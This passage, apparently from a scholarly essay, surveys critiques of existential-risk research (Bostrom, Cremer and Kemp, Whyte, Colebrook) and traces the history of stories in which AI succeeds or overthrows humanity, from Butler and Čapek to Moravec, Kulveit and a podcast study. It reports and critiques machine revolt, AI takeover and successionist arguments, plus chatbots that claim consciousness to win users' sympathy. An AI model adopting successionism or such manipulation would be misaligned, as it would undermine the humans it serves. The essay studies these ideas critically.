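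Governments agreed in the 1980s to stop producing the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. If they hadn't, Burton argues, the damage might have continued until it threatened everyone. We can call ozone loss endurable only because people treated it as urgent. He makes a similar point about terrorism. A group that used a doomsday weapon might be reacting to invasions, poverty or the effects of climate change, and dealing with those problems earlier might have prevented the attack.

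A simple calculation supports him. Suppose a major war has a 20% chance of happening this century and, if it happened, would raise the chance of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point. Preventing the war would then cut existential risk by 0.2 percentage points. That is four times the 0.05% risk from the asteroid in the earlier example, even though the war itself would count as endurable. Burton acknowledges that Bostrom's definitions allow this reasoning, but he worries that people who consider each category of risk separately will neglect it.

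Burton also wants researchers to study flood myths, religious texts and science fiction to learn how people face the end. He defends this by making fun of Bostrom's calculation that cutting existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives. Surely, Burton suggests, reading some myths could cut the risk by that much, and it would be cheap. But almost anything could, so the calculation can't help us choose between funding the study of myths and the study of asteroids.

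Burton's most radical suggestion is that humans may survive in the long run, probably in some posthuman form, only if they loosen their fixation on survival. A species that trusts technical reasoning completely might keep building the tools that destroy it. Burton presents this only as a possibility. Even if he is right, he is recommending a better way to survive, like advising an insomniac to stop trying so hard to sleep. The advice doesn't imply that survival is unimportant, or that it would be fine for something else to survive instead.

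### Genocide and the scale of a risk

More disturbingly, Bostrom's scheme gives genocide as an example of a "local terminal risk", because it can destroy a people without endangering the species. He also wrote that, from the perspective of humankind as a whole, even the worst wars and epidemics were "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". In 2013 he remarked that the world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register" on a graph of world population.

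Schuster and Woods find this callous and mistaken. People who commit genocide want to permanently remove some ways of being human from the Earth and impose their own. Schuster and Woods cite Hannah Arendt, who described the concentration camps as laboratories for changing human nature. They conclude that genocide fits Bostrom's own definition because it is an attempt to permanently limit humanity's potential.

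That conclusion is too strong. A genocidal regime that conquered the world and could never fall would be an existential catastrophe on Bostrom's definition, but a regime that murders millions and then loses a war has not permanently limited what humanity can do. Schuster and Woods grant that a particular genocide may not immediately endanger humanity as a whole.

Bostrom's defenders can also say that classing events by scale doesn't rank their victims. A doctor who calls one outbreak local and another global isn't saying that patients in the local one matter less. This is a good defence of the categories but a weaker defence of how Bostrom uses them, because he also argues about where money and effort should go. If 10¹⁶ people could live in the future, cutting the risk of extinction by one in ten million saves a billion lives in expectation. Someone who accepts that calculation will usually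 put a tiny reduction in extinction risk ahead of stopping a genocide, so the people facing the genocide would get no help even though each victim counts equally in the calculation.

The graph is also misleading because it shows only the world's total population, which can't show the loss of a people. Many further-loss theorists say that human extinction would be bad partly because languages, art and unfinished projects would end with us. When a people dies out, its language, art and projects end too. So anyone who gives this reason for preventing human extinction should regard the extinction of a people as a smaller loss of the same kind, in addition to the deaths. Only those who care solely about the number of happy lives can say that survivors elsewhere will make up for that loss.

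Schuster and Woods also accuse the field of ignoring what others have written. Bostrom had complained that a search of the Scopus database found 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. Schuster and Woods repeated the search in March 2020 and found 2,103 on dung beetles, 100 on human extinction and 7,166 on genocide. They reasonably ask why people who study human extinction have taken so little interest in research on genocide.

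### Worlds that have already ended

In *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene*, the Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Powys Whyte criticises stories that present climate change as a coming fall from stability into horror. He mentions novels such as *The Bone Clocks*, an article calling for new dystopian fiction, and United Nations debates that compare climate change to two world wars. He points out that colonised peoples have already endured the disasters feared in these works, including ecosystem collapse, economic ruin, forced relocation and the break-up of cultures.

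In the nineteenth century, the United States moved many Potawatomi from the Great Lakes to Kansas and Oklahoma. The climate there was different, and they lost access to plants and animals that their way of life had depended on. Losing all access to a species can affect a people much as its extinction would. Whyte quotes the botanist Robin Kimmerer on the present crisis: "Once again, we are in a situation of forced climate change adaptation". He thinks that his ancestors would have seen the present as a dystopia.

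He infers that the familiar story of a safe present and a dreadful future comes from people whose present is safe. That seems right, and it affects who counts as an expert, because communities that have rebuilt their institutions after a catastrophe know things that people planning for their first one don't.

Whyte's argument works less well against warnings of extinction, which he mentions only in passing. The Potawatomi can speak of surviving an apocalypse because some of them survived, whereas extinction would leave nobody to adapt and no rebuilt community to learn from. Schuster and Woods use Whyte against Bostrom's claim that human-made existential risk began with nuclear weapons. They have a good point about suffering, but no weapon before 1945 could have killed everybody.

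Still, the history Whyte describes was large even by the standards of risk researchers. He quotes an estimate that colonisation led to the loss of 50 million Indigenous people in the Americas. The world then had perhaps 500 million people, so about a tenth of humanity died, which is one common threshold for a global catastrophe. It looks like a series of local events only if we count each destroyed nation separately. Following the whole process, as Burton advises, would give a truer picture.

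In *Worlding beyond 'the' 'end' of 'the world'*, Mitchell and Chaudhury (2020) examine popular and influential writing on human extinction, global catastrophe and ecological collapse, and ask whose world its writers expect to end. They conclude that these narratives serve "securing white futures" rather than a general concern for the future. They recommend Black, Indigenous and other non-white visions of the future instead.

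Mitchell and Chaudhury cite, among other examples, a 2008 chapter in which the economist Robin Hanson suggested preparing for disaster by stocking a refuge with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, who would know how to live without industry. They would have to be "disciplined enough to wait peacefully in the refuge" until it was safe to leave. Mitchell and Chaudhury took this as a proposal to imprison and enslave people of colour for the sake of whiteness. Hanson replied in *Bizarre Accusations* that he had meant to hire them, as one might hire a guide for a hike. He said he didn't much care about their race and asked how repopulating the world with people of colour could possibly promote whiteness.

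Hanson is right about his own chapter, which doesn't mention force. "Disciplined" most naturally suggests that the people in the refuge would need patience. His last question is also good. But he also expected the survivors to retrace their ancestors' path from foraging to farming, and to consider returning to industry once there were enough of them. If they were the only people left, they would be humanity, and they might decide to keep foraging. Under Bostrom's definition, a permanent decision to do so would be an existential catastrophe, since the survivors would never reach what he calls technological maturity. Mitchell and Chaudhury could have made this criticism without accusing anyone of planning slavery.

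### Which humanity, and whose potential

The philosopher and cultural theorist Claire Colebrook asks what people want to save when they set out to save humanity. In *Lives worth living*, Colebrook (2018) criticizes Bostrom's catastrophe scenarios. In passages quoted in *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, a chapter of *Calamity Theory*, she argues that he defines humanity by an ability, intelligence, so that losing it would count as extinction, while the loss of a people would be "merely" genocide. She infers that a theory that values humanity for its intelligence must rank some lives as less worthy than others, and she connects this with the treatment of disabled people.

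The conclusion doesn't necessarily follow. Bostrom could want intelligence to survive and still count every person equally, just as I can want the world to go on having music without thinking that musicians have more rights than anyone else. But some of his choices make Colebrook's suspicion understandable. His 2002 list includes "dysgenic pressures", a possible decline in a population's inherited abilities, although he expected other developments to make this irrelevant. And if intelligence is the thing to preserve, a more intelligent machine could preserve it better than we can. Colebrook rejects this premise, which leads towards humanity's replacement.

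She later extended the argument to films in *Who Would You Kill to Save the World?* (2023). According to Combined Academic Publishers' *2024 Hugh J. Silverman Book Prize in Philosophy and Literature*, she argues that "the world" of post-apocalyptic cinema is affluent Western society. On this reading, saving the world means keeping comfortable viewers from living like the poor people whose suffering they watch. That may be a fair account of many films. The critique applies to climate scenarios in which rich countries lose their comforts, but much less to a plague that kills everyone.

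In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) make the most careful case against the field. They describe a "techno-utopian approach" that combines transhumanism, which values the search for posthuman ways of living; total utilitarianism, which seeks the greatest total well-being; and strong longtermism, which holds that in some situations we must choose whatever is best for the far future. They find this approach in Bostrom's papers and, to varying degrees, in widely read books by Ord, Tegmark and MacAskill.

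Few people seem to hold all three views. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. A 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association found that 90% were male and the median age was in the early thirties. Cremer and Kemp admit that an unpopular view may be true, but they argue that a group with unusual values shouldn't define the risks for everyone, especially when governments listen to its advice and billionaires fund its research.

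They show how much depends on those values by imagining that humans live sustainably and equally for a billion years without major new technology. We can illustrate their point with Greaves's formula by setting the expected value of the future at 100 and the value after extinction at zero, and counting a loss of more than 90 as an existential catastrophe. A transhumanist might give the billion peaceful years a value of 5, since they contain so few of the possible posthuman lives. Settling for them would then lose 95, which is an existential catastrophe. Someone who agreed on every fact about this future but cared more about equality and freedom might give it 60, so the loss would be only 40 and would not be an existential catastrophe.

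Ord tries to avoid the problem by leaving open what humanity's potential is. He proposes that we first make ourselves safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" to decide what to aim for. Cremer and Kemp answer that we need some idea of our potential before we can tell what threatens it. Extinction is an easy case, because nearly everyone wants to avoid it. But people who disagree about whether a world without industry would be a tragedy will also disagree about when we have become safe. Cremer and Kemp also ask who Ord means by "we" when he writes that "we" will have time to think.

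Cremer and Kemp recommend studying three questions separately: how likely extinction is, how bad it would be, and what kind of society is best. This would prevent a common confusion, in which journalists have repeatedly reported Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century as the chance of extinction. Cremer and Kemp also want ordinary citizens to deliberate about which risks are worth taking.

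Their proposal to separate the questions seems clearly right. Democracy would help with some of the other complaints, but not all. Animals and future people can't take part, and a small people like the Potawatomi could easily lose a vote. Most participants in Schubert's experiments didn't find extinction uniquely bad until somebody described the future it would prevent, so a public assembly might give extinction less weight than the experts do, at least at first.

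### What a biased warning is worth

None of these criticisms makes an engineered plague less dangerous. It would kill Potawatomi people as well as Oxford philosophers, and people with poor housing and little medical care would probably die first. Anyone who cares about those people has a strong reason to prevent such a plague.

That reason doesn't depend on utilitarianism or on posthumans, since people who disagree about Being Extinct nearly all agree that killing everyone would be terrible. Whyte's own ethics supplies another reason. He describes an Anishinaabe word, *aanikoobijigan*, that means both ancestor and descendant, and a practice of asking what past and future generations would think of our choices. Extinction would permanently end that practice.

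An asteroid's orbit would be the same if everyone tracking it were a rich white man, and other people could check the measurements. Many estimates of existential risk are harder to check because they rest on judgement, so critics of the field's narrow membership have a stronger case there. Ten forecasters with the same training, friends and funders provide less evidence than ten who reached the same number independently. Cremer and Kemp point out that most of the field works in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. That is a reason to ask other people for estimates, which might be lower or higher.

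Cremer and Kemp complained that researchers ranked AI above better-documented dangers on the basis of stories about a system nobody had built. That complaint is considerably weaker now that companies have built much of that system. But they also objected that *The Precipice* recommended research on making advanced AI safe, rather than delaying or stopping its development. That objection looks stronger now that the heads of OpenAI themselves propose limits.

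Talk of apocalypse can also serve the less powerful. *Apocalypse from Below* lists Mitchell and Chaudhury among the thinkers who associate it with authoritarian and discriminatory policies, but notes that other political theorists have recently begun to defend it. People who have little to lose from the end of the present order may have good reasons to talk about apocalypse.

The critics' strongest argument is that the burdens of preventing extinction would fall unequally, even though extinction would kill everyone. Bostrom has suggested that a world with very dangerous technology might need extreme, ubiquitous surveillance. People whom the police already treat as suspects would probably suffer most from it, and an authoritarian government could take it over. The fact that extinction is bad for everyone doesn't settle who should decide whether the added safety is worth these harms.

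### Why the critics don't want a successor

A person could accept every good point in these critiques and still have no reason to want humans replaced. If no species deserves a special place, neither does an artificial one. An AI civilisation that covered the land with solar panels and data centres would be no better for elephants, so someone who objects to human domination should object to that too.

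The complaint that "humanity" leaves people out is an even clearer argument against replacement. The people it leaves out would go extinct with everyone else, and they would have had the least say in designing whatever came next. Several critics therefore regard the posthuman future as the same elite project under another name. Schuster and Woods cite the geographer Kathryn Yusoff, who argues that talk of a single human "we" conceals a history of colonial mining and racial power. They add that the machines meant to save "us" would need minerals taken mostly from Black and Brown communities.

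Schuster and Woods are especially struck by Bostrom's claim that never becoming posthuman would be an existential failure. In an essay drafted in 2007, Bostrom described four possible futures: extinction, repeated collapse, a plateau and posthumanity. Schuster and Woods read him as saying that only posthumanity is a worthy goal. They think this makes becoming posthuman an obligation rather than an option, and implies that people content to remain human are letting down trillions of imaginary descendants.

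*The Existential Roots of Existential Risk* offers an alternative from the philosopher Hans Jonas. He held that humans are the only beings we know of who can take responsibility for others, and that our first duty is to make sure such beings continue to exist. In his view, we owe future people a habitable world and the ability to make their own moral choices, but not perfection. A conscious AI might be able to take responsibility too, so Jonas's argument doesn't quite show that our heirs must be human. But he also wanted "a mankind worthy of the human name" to inhabit the Earth in all future time, which rules out replacement. Schuster and Woods disagree with him on that last point because they doubt that anyone can plan for all future time. They would also welcome some ways of living alongside some kinds of superintelligence.

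According to the introduction to *A Conversation with Claire Colebrook* (Bennett, Gilbert and colleagues, 2022), Colebrook thinks we shouldn't try to save the human and its world from extinction, and that facing extinction might free us for a new loyalty to planetary life. This comes closer than anything in Jonas to accepting the end of humanity. But she is just as critical of posthumans who want to persist at any cost, so we can't count her as a supporter of AI heirs. Chipato and Chandler are wary even of the Indigenous and Black futures that other critics recommend, because they think these futures can bring back old ideas of progress and control.

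A person can despise elite projects and still hope for posthumans. The philosopher Ray Brassier, whom Schuster and Woods discuss, wants to use technology to remake the human condition for the sake of equality and an end to suffering. He asks what is reasonable about accepting birth, suffering and death as given. But he would have to explain how everyone could get the technology at once, which Schuster and Woods say has never happened with any technology. If only some people got it, they might become so superior that nobody else could ever catch up.

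## The charge that the successor story is a cliché

Another objection to the successor story is that it is a cliché. When Elon Musk says that we will be like pet Labradors to superintelligent machines, he is repeating a comparison that Samuel Butler, then a young sheep farmer in New Zealand, published in a newspaper in 1863. If people who forecast humanity's replacement are retelling a Victorian plot, perhaps we should take them less seriously. That depends on what is supposed to be wrong with an old story.

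### From Butler to Moravec

People imagined intelligent machines long before anyone thought such machines might replace us. A Royal Society report on stories about AI traces them back at least to Homer's *Iliad*, from about 800 BCE. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), the scientist destroys the mate he is making for his creature because their offspring might endanger humanity. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) dates the idea of machines as our evolutionary successors to Butler's letter, published four years after Darwin's *Origin of Species*.

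Butler noticed that machines were improving far faster than animals or plants, and concluded that we "are ourselves creating our own successors". He thought humans would become to machines what horses and dogs are to us. He expected the machines to treat us kindly, because they would need us to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce. But he thought they might one day reproduce without us, and he ended his letter by demanding the destruction of every machine.

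Butler then changed his mind more than once. In 1865 he described machines as extensions of the human body that could improve our species. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), machines and people evolve together because buyers and manufacturers keep paying for better machines, and people may grow feeble as a result. Within ten years he had described people being replaced by machines, merging with them, and slowly becoming dependent on them.

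Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later a famous economist, told a Cambridge debating society about a robot whose brain consisted of wheels joined by bands. The band between two wheels tightened whenever they moved together, which let the robot learn by association. Marshall thought it might also build slightly varied copies of itself, and that the copies best at finding fuel would last longest.

George Eliot took up the subject in *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), her last published book. One chapter is a dialogue about self-reproducing machines, mass unemployment and the decay of human minds and bodies. Butler suspected her of copying him, but Eliot added what is still the most important objection to machine successors, that they might not be conscious. She imagined machines filling the planet with mute speeches and discussions, with "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence".

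The Czech writer Karel Čapek added a revolt in his play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot". Artificial workers besiege the last humans in the factory that makes them. The robots can't produce more of their kind without a secret formula, and the humans have nothing else to bargain with. According to Taylor and Dorin, most writers of the period saw the evolution of machines as inevitable, and only Čapek seriously explored human control over their reproduction. In the play that control fails, but two robots fall in love at the end and go off as a new Adam and Eve.

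The crystallographer J. D. Bernal imagined humans turning themselves into their own successors. *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) describes people who gradually replace their organs with artificial parts and live in hollow globes in space, each about ten miles across and home to 20,000 or 30,000 people. The inhabitants build more globes, and competition for sunlight eventually leads some to leave the solar system. Bernal called normal man "an evolutionary dead end". But he also thought people might prefer a simpler life closer to nature, or the species might split, with one branch taking each path.

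*Last and First Men* (1930), a novel by the British philosopher Olaf Stapledon, follows eighteen human species that succeed one another over about two billion years. Some evolve from the survivors of a catastrophe, while others are deliberately created by the species before them. The Third Men build giant brains, which turn on their makers and later design their own successor because they recognise what they themselves lack. Stapledon's history is not one of steady progress, since civilisations collapse and human descendants sometimes live as animals for millions of years.

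In John W. Campbell's story "The Last Evolution" (1932), humans and machines live together peacefully until aliens invade. The machines design increasingly clever machines to fight the invaders, and the last of these wins but is the only survivor. Campbell's main addition was to have the last two humans take comfort in the thought that "the children of men still live" and that the machines will go on.

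Hans Moravec, who was building robots himself, turned that consolation into a forecast. In a passage quoted in Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), he says the prospect doesn't alarm him much, because future machines will be our "mind children", or "ourselves in more potent form".

Five parts recur in these stories and in more recent ones:

- an evolutionary ladder with machines on the next rung, as in Butler's letter and in Sutton's stages of cosmic history;
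- machines as humanity's children, as in Campbell and Moravec;
- a torch that humanity passes on as it dies, as in Campbell's story and Faggella's talk of a flame;
- a single heir species that takes over everything;
- an uprising against the makers, as in Čapek's play and Philip K. Dick's "Second Variety" (1953), where killer robots design their own offspring.

Scholars of fiction recognise some of the same story elements. The essay collection *AI narratives* has a chapter by Beth Singler on AI as a child and one by Kanta Dihal on slavery and revolt. But some of the repetition may come from the choice of books. Taylor and Dorin searched mainly in English and note that most of the writers they covered were young white men.

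### Race and the fear of being overtaken

For *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and nonfiction. They sorted what people say about AI into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: AI will give us much longer lives | Inhumanity: we will lose our identity |
| Ease: nobody will have to work | Obsolescence: nobody will need us |
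| Gratification: AI will fulfil our desires | Alienation: we will no longer need one another |
| Dominance: AI will give us power over others | Uprising: AI will turn against us |

In their scheme, control separates each hope from its fear. *Public sentiments on the fourth industrial revolution* (2024) connects the last pair with military AI, where people want security but fear losing command of the weapons. Successionism doesn't fit neatly into any row, because successionists accept the obsolescence that other people fear and regard losing control as acceptable or even good.

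Cave and Dihal also argue in *The Whiteness of AI* that these stories carry assumptions about race. Androids in films are mostly white or have white features, and even AIs without bodies, such as HAL 9000, have voices that sound white. Cave and Dihal think the fact that most of the filmmakers are white doesn't fully explain this. They argue that white audiences associate intelligence, professionalism and power with white people, so a machine with those qualities looks white to them. They add that white machines can do the servants' work in an imagined utopia, which then needs no people of colour.

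The argument applies most directly to machine successors that surpass us. Dihal told the University of Cambridge that white culture "can't imagine being taken over by superior beings" who resemble races it has treated as inferior. She and Cave point to *Blade Runner*, which is about a slave rebellion but casts white actors as the slaves. In a follow-up, *Race and AI*, they argue that white machines get a wide range of roles not given to people of colour, who are limited to a few stereotyped ones.

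Quillette's *The White of the AI* (2021) objects that the essence of AI is the automation of mathematics and logic, not white oppression. That is true of the technology, but Cave and Dihal are writing about how people picture it. A better objection is that film-makers of the period gave white actors most of the leading parts, human or robot, so white androids may show nothing special about attitudes to AI. Comparing the robots with the human characters in the same films would help separate the two explanations. Dihal's claim about what white culture can't imagine is also too strong, since British readers a century ago loved stories about Fu Manchu, a Chinese genius who wanted to conquer the West.

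The critics have a stronger case when they object to the idea of an evolutionary ladder. European colonisers treated their better ships and guns as proof that their civilisation was more advanced and had a right to rule. Someone who says that cleverer machines are *entitled* to our place makes the same inference, whatever colour he imagines the machines to be. The colonial precedent is a good reason to distrust that inference, but it doesn't show that machines won't overtake us.

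### What a cliché can prove

A cliché is a phrase or story repeated so often that people no longer think about it. Calling the successor story a cliché might mean that it is unoriginal, that it spreads for reasons unrelated to its truth, or that it keeps people from noticing other possibilities. These charges need different evidence, and proving one would not prove the others.

Unoriginality alone does little to show that an idea is false, since a cliché such as "smoking kills" can be true. The main arguments against successors are also old. If we dismissed Moravec because Butler had the idea first, we would also have to dismiss the modern worry about unconscious successors, because Eliot raised it in 1879.

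Unoriginality can make agreement weaker evidence. Suppose you think, for your own reasons, that AI has a 20% chance of replacing humanity, and then ten experts tell you they expect it to. If each had reached that view independently, and each opinion doubled the odds, the odds would rise from 1:4 to 256:1, a probability of over 99%. If all ten got the idea from the same novel, their agreement would count as roughly one opinion, and the probability would rise only to 33%. If the novelist would have written the same plot whether or not it was likely to come true, the probability would stay at 20%.

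Even the worst of these discoveries only returns you to your starting estimate of 20%. An explanation of why people tell a story can cancel the support that their telling it seemed to provide, but it gives you no new evidence that the story is false. To go below 20%, you would need a reason based on AI itself rather than on the people talking about it.

It is also hard to tell copying from independent invention. Marshall's papers stayed unpublished until 1994, and he may never have seen a letter in a New Zealand newspaper. If he hadn't, two people reached similar conclusions separately, though not fully independently, since both were thinking about Darwin.

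### Kulveit's explanation of why successionism spreads

Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, tries to explain why people might take up successionism, whether or not it is true. He starts with cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash. Most people who build advanced AI know the argument that we would struggle to control minds much more powerful than ours. They build it anyway, but almost everyone wants to think of themselves as a good person.

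Kulveit lists several other sources of discomfort. It is sad to think that machines will make our achievements irrelevant, and dreadful to think about extinction. People want to be on the winning side of history. They have also learned from two centuries of experience that technology usually makes life better, which conflicts with what they hear about AI.

An idea that relieves this discomfort has an advantage. Successionism relieves nearly all of it, because a builder who believes it can see himself as a hero, with history on his side and a good future ahead. Kulveit thinks people put the idea together from older material, such as contempt for human stupidity, the campaign against speciesism, the image of machines as children, and the belief that progress can't be stopped. He adds that chatbots may now help spread it. A chatbot that claims to be conscious can win users' sympathy and attention,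 so milder talk of partnership and cosmic evolution may spread with it.

This account is plausible. If Kulveit is right, successionism should grow as human-level AI gets closer, and should be most common among people near its development. The New York symposium, with guests from several AI companies, is consistent with that. But its organisers chose whom to invite, and nobody seems to have compared how common successionism is among AI developers and among people in other professions.

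The account also explains less than it appears to. Kulveit acknowledges that people more often relieve the same discomfort in other ways, such as telling themselves that the good guys should build AI first or that the risk isn't very high. So dissonance might explain why a worried engineer wants a comforting belief, but not why he chooses this one. It doesn't explain Butler either, who had no AI to feel guilty about. Kulveit could fairly answer that he is explaining how the idea spreads, not who thought of it.

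He acknowledges that none of this refutes successionism. He does think successionism is false and dangerous, but his separate arguments against it are more useful for deciding whether he is right. One is that successionists defend the modest claim that some kind of succession might be desirable one day, then act as though they had defended the much bolder claim that whatever succession happens if we do nothing will be good. This objection doesn't depend on successionists' motives.

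### The same argument against fear of AI

The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that one could write much the same essay about AI safety. He argued that people who warn of catastrophe also get to be heroes, with an important secret that the public hasn't grasped and a close community that shares it. Ngo thought it bad form to analyse opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. Kulveit accepted part of this and said he had similar concerns about the spread of belief in doom.

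Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, compares warnings about AI with religious prophecies of the end of the world. The prophecies tend to have six steps: a corrupt present, a warning, a time of suffering, a moment when humanity's survival is at stake, a rescue, and a utopia. In the AI version, mass unemployment is the suffering, misaligned superintelligence is the threat, and the engineer who solves alignment is the saviour. Thelot concludes that the warnings matter less for policy than as an expression of ancient anxieties, and mentions a list of more than 200 failed predictions of the apocalypse.

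But an ordinary cancer diagnosis fits the same six steps. The patient is ill, the doctor warns her, the treatment is miserable, her life is in danger, the surgeon operates and she recovers. The story's resemblance to the Book of Revelation is no reason for her to ignore the doctor. The list of failed predictions is also less reassuring than it looks, since nobody would be left to record a correct one. The list is still a good reason to distrust people who claim to know the date.

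Thelot also asks who gets saved. The Nation raised much the same worry about merging with machines. This worry doesn't depend on any comparison with religion.

### Counting the arguments on a podcast

Judging how repetitive arguments about AI are requires collecting and comparing many of them. *Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025 and since revised, does this for Lex Fridman's podcast. Nghi Truong, Phanish Puranam and Özgecan Koçak analysed 463 episodes from 2018 to April 2025, with 408 different guests. Two language models separately broke each guest's views on AI into conclusions and their supporting premises, including unstated ones. A third model compared the results and produced a final version. The researchers call each conclusion with its premises a reasoning chain.

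They then grouped chains that worked in the same way. One group of arguments is about whether advanced AI is humanity's protector or its successor. They counted 20 chains on the optimistic side, which used 7 different mechanisms, and 16 on the pessimistic side, which used 6.

| Mechanism | Side | Chains | Guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes humans obsolete and becomes the successor species | Pessimistic | 7 | 6 |
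| AI solves other threats to our survival | Optimistic | 6 | 5 |
| AI carries life from Earth into space, even if humans die | Optimistic | 4 | 4 |
| The loss of all consciousness destroys all value | Pessimistic | 3 | 2 |
| Machines outlast fragile humans over cosmic time | Pessimistic | 2 | 2 |
| Competition favours AI over humans | Pessimistic | 2 | 1 |

The successor species is the most common mechanism in the group, so there is some repetition, but it is fairly modest. The 36 chains contain thirteen mechanisms, an average of fewer than three chains each, and five of the mechanisms came from a single guest. Only six of the 408 guests made the successor-species argument, although many of the others never discussed AI risk.

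The study also can't show that the guests were copying anyone. Some of the similarity comes from the sorting, since grouping people ignores the differences between them. The same host also asked similar questions throughout. And six people might make the same argument because they read the same books, or because it is the obvious thing to say about machines that keep getting better. To show copying, a study would have to trace particular phrases and ideas from one speaker or book to the next.

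It also found that the guests rarely relied on the film version of the danger, a hostile uprising. Four described one, while twelve argued that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would eliminate us without needing to hate us. Guests on both sides also explained away their opponents' views. Two attributed fear of AI to a century of robot stories, and another attributed it to men who are used to being the cleverest person in the room. On the other side, six blamed weak safety efforts on complacency or denial.

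When Truong, Puranam and Koçak paired optimists with pessimists on extinction, they found that the first point of disagreement was moral in only about 1% of cases and was usually about causes, predictions or definitions. More than 90% of the moral premises were unstated. The podcast therefore contains very little argument about whether a world of machines would be good, which is the question that divides successionists from everyone else.

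### Taking the familiar parts away

The most serious version of the charge is that people accept the conclusion because the plot is familiar, when they should accept it because of the argument. One way to check is to remove the familiar parts one at a time from a modern argument, such as Shiller's, which has explicit premises. In the earlier example based on his argument, the same resources could support either 10 billion humans with 50 billion units of welfare in total, or 30 billion artificial beings with 270 billion units.

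Sutton's argument relies heavily on the idea of an evolutionary ladder, because his reason for welcoming machines is that they come next. Shiller doesn't need that idea. He claims only that artificial beings would have better lives, never that they rank above us.

The image of machines as children is almost as easy to remove. Shiller compares replacement with choosing which child to have, but his main principle concerns future generations and doesn't depend on the comparison. Moravec would find the image harder to give up, since it is his reason for not being alarmed. It is also a strange image to use in favour of extinction, because parents usually hope to live alongside their children for decades, and most would be appalled if their children wanted to replace them immediately.

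Shiller's case for humans disappearing rests on a real premise, that humans and artificial beings would compete for limited resources. The metaphor of passing the torch gives no reason for humans to disappear, since one torch can light another and stay lit.

Even with that premise, Shiller's argument supports human extinction only if he also assumes a single heir. Without that assumption, it supports only a mostly artificial world. Suppose we reserve 1% of the resources for humans. That would support 100 million people, and total welfare would fall from 270 billion units to 267.8 billion, a loss of about 0.8%. Someone who cares only about the total would still refuse, but anyone who gives even slight weight to variety, to keeping a backup, or to the chance that the machines feel nothing would accept such a small loss.

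Shiller rejects force, so removing the uprising from the story doesn't affect his argument. It also makes little difference to people who fear AI, because a machine could take our land for some other purpose without rebelling. Rejecting the film plot therefore doesn't refute the better arguments on either side.

### What the familiar plot leaves out

Several futures don't fit the story in which humanity hands the world to one machine heir, and the older authors had already described many of them. Bernal's divided humanity would have two heirs, one mechanical and one close to nature. Campbell wrote "The Machine" (1935) three years after the story in which he consoled his last humans. In it, a thinking machine decides that its care is making people helpless and leaves the planet so that they can learn to live independently. Butler's letter of 1865 also contains much that would appeal to the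 critics who prefer symbiosis.

A successor could also fail, though people who see succession as the next step up seldom consider this. In Joseph Kelleam's story "Rust" (1939), robots survive the end of humanity but wear out before they can build replacements. One of Fridman's guests described a less bleak version, in which AI becomes superintelligent before it can maintain its own power stations and factories. If civilisation then collapsed, the AI would die out and some humans would outlive it.

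Humans could lose the leading role without a dramatic event or another agent taking over. In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live underground and depend on a global machine for everything. The machine has no plan to replace them, but they forget how to live without it, and it breaks down. A guest on the podcast similarly argued that people will stop learning the skills that keep civilisation running once AI has them.

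The machines might also be less capable than the people relying on them believe. Falk (2020) argued in *Artificial Stupidity* that fear of superhuman machines distracts the public from this more immediate danger. AI progress since then has made superintelligence look much less like a distraction. But the danger Falk described remains, because a system can be brilliant at mathematics and still be a poor judge of which prisoner to release.

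The most important omission is probably the danger people pose to one another. Seven of Fridman's guests argued that AI could give a few companies or governments enough power to control everyone else, perhaps permanently. A plot about humans and machines has no obvious place for this, because the winners would be human and the machines would be under their control. *Homo sapiens* would survive, but most of humanity would have lost control of its future.
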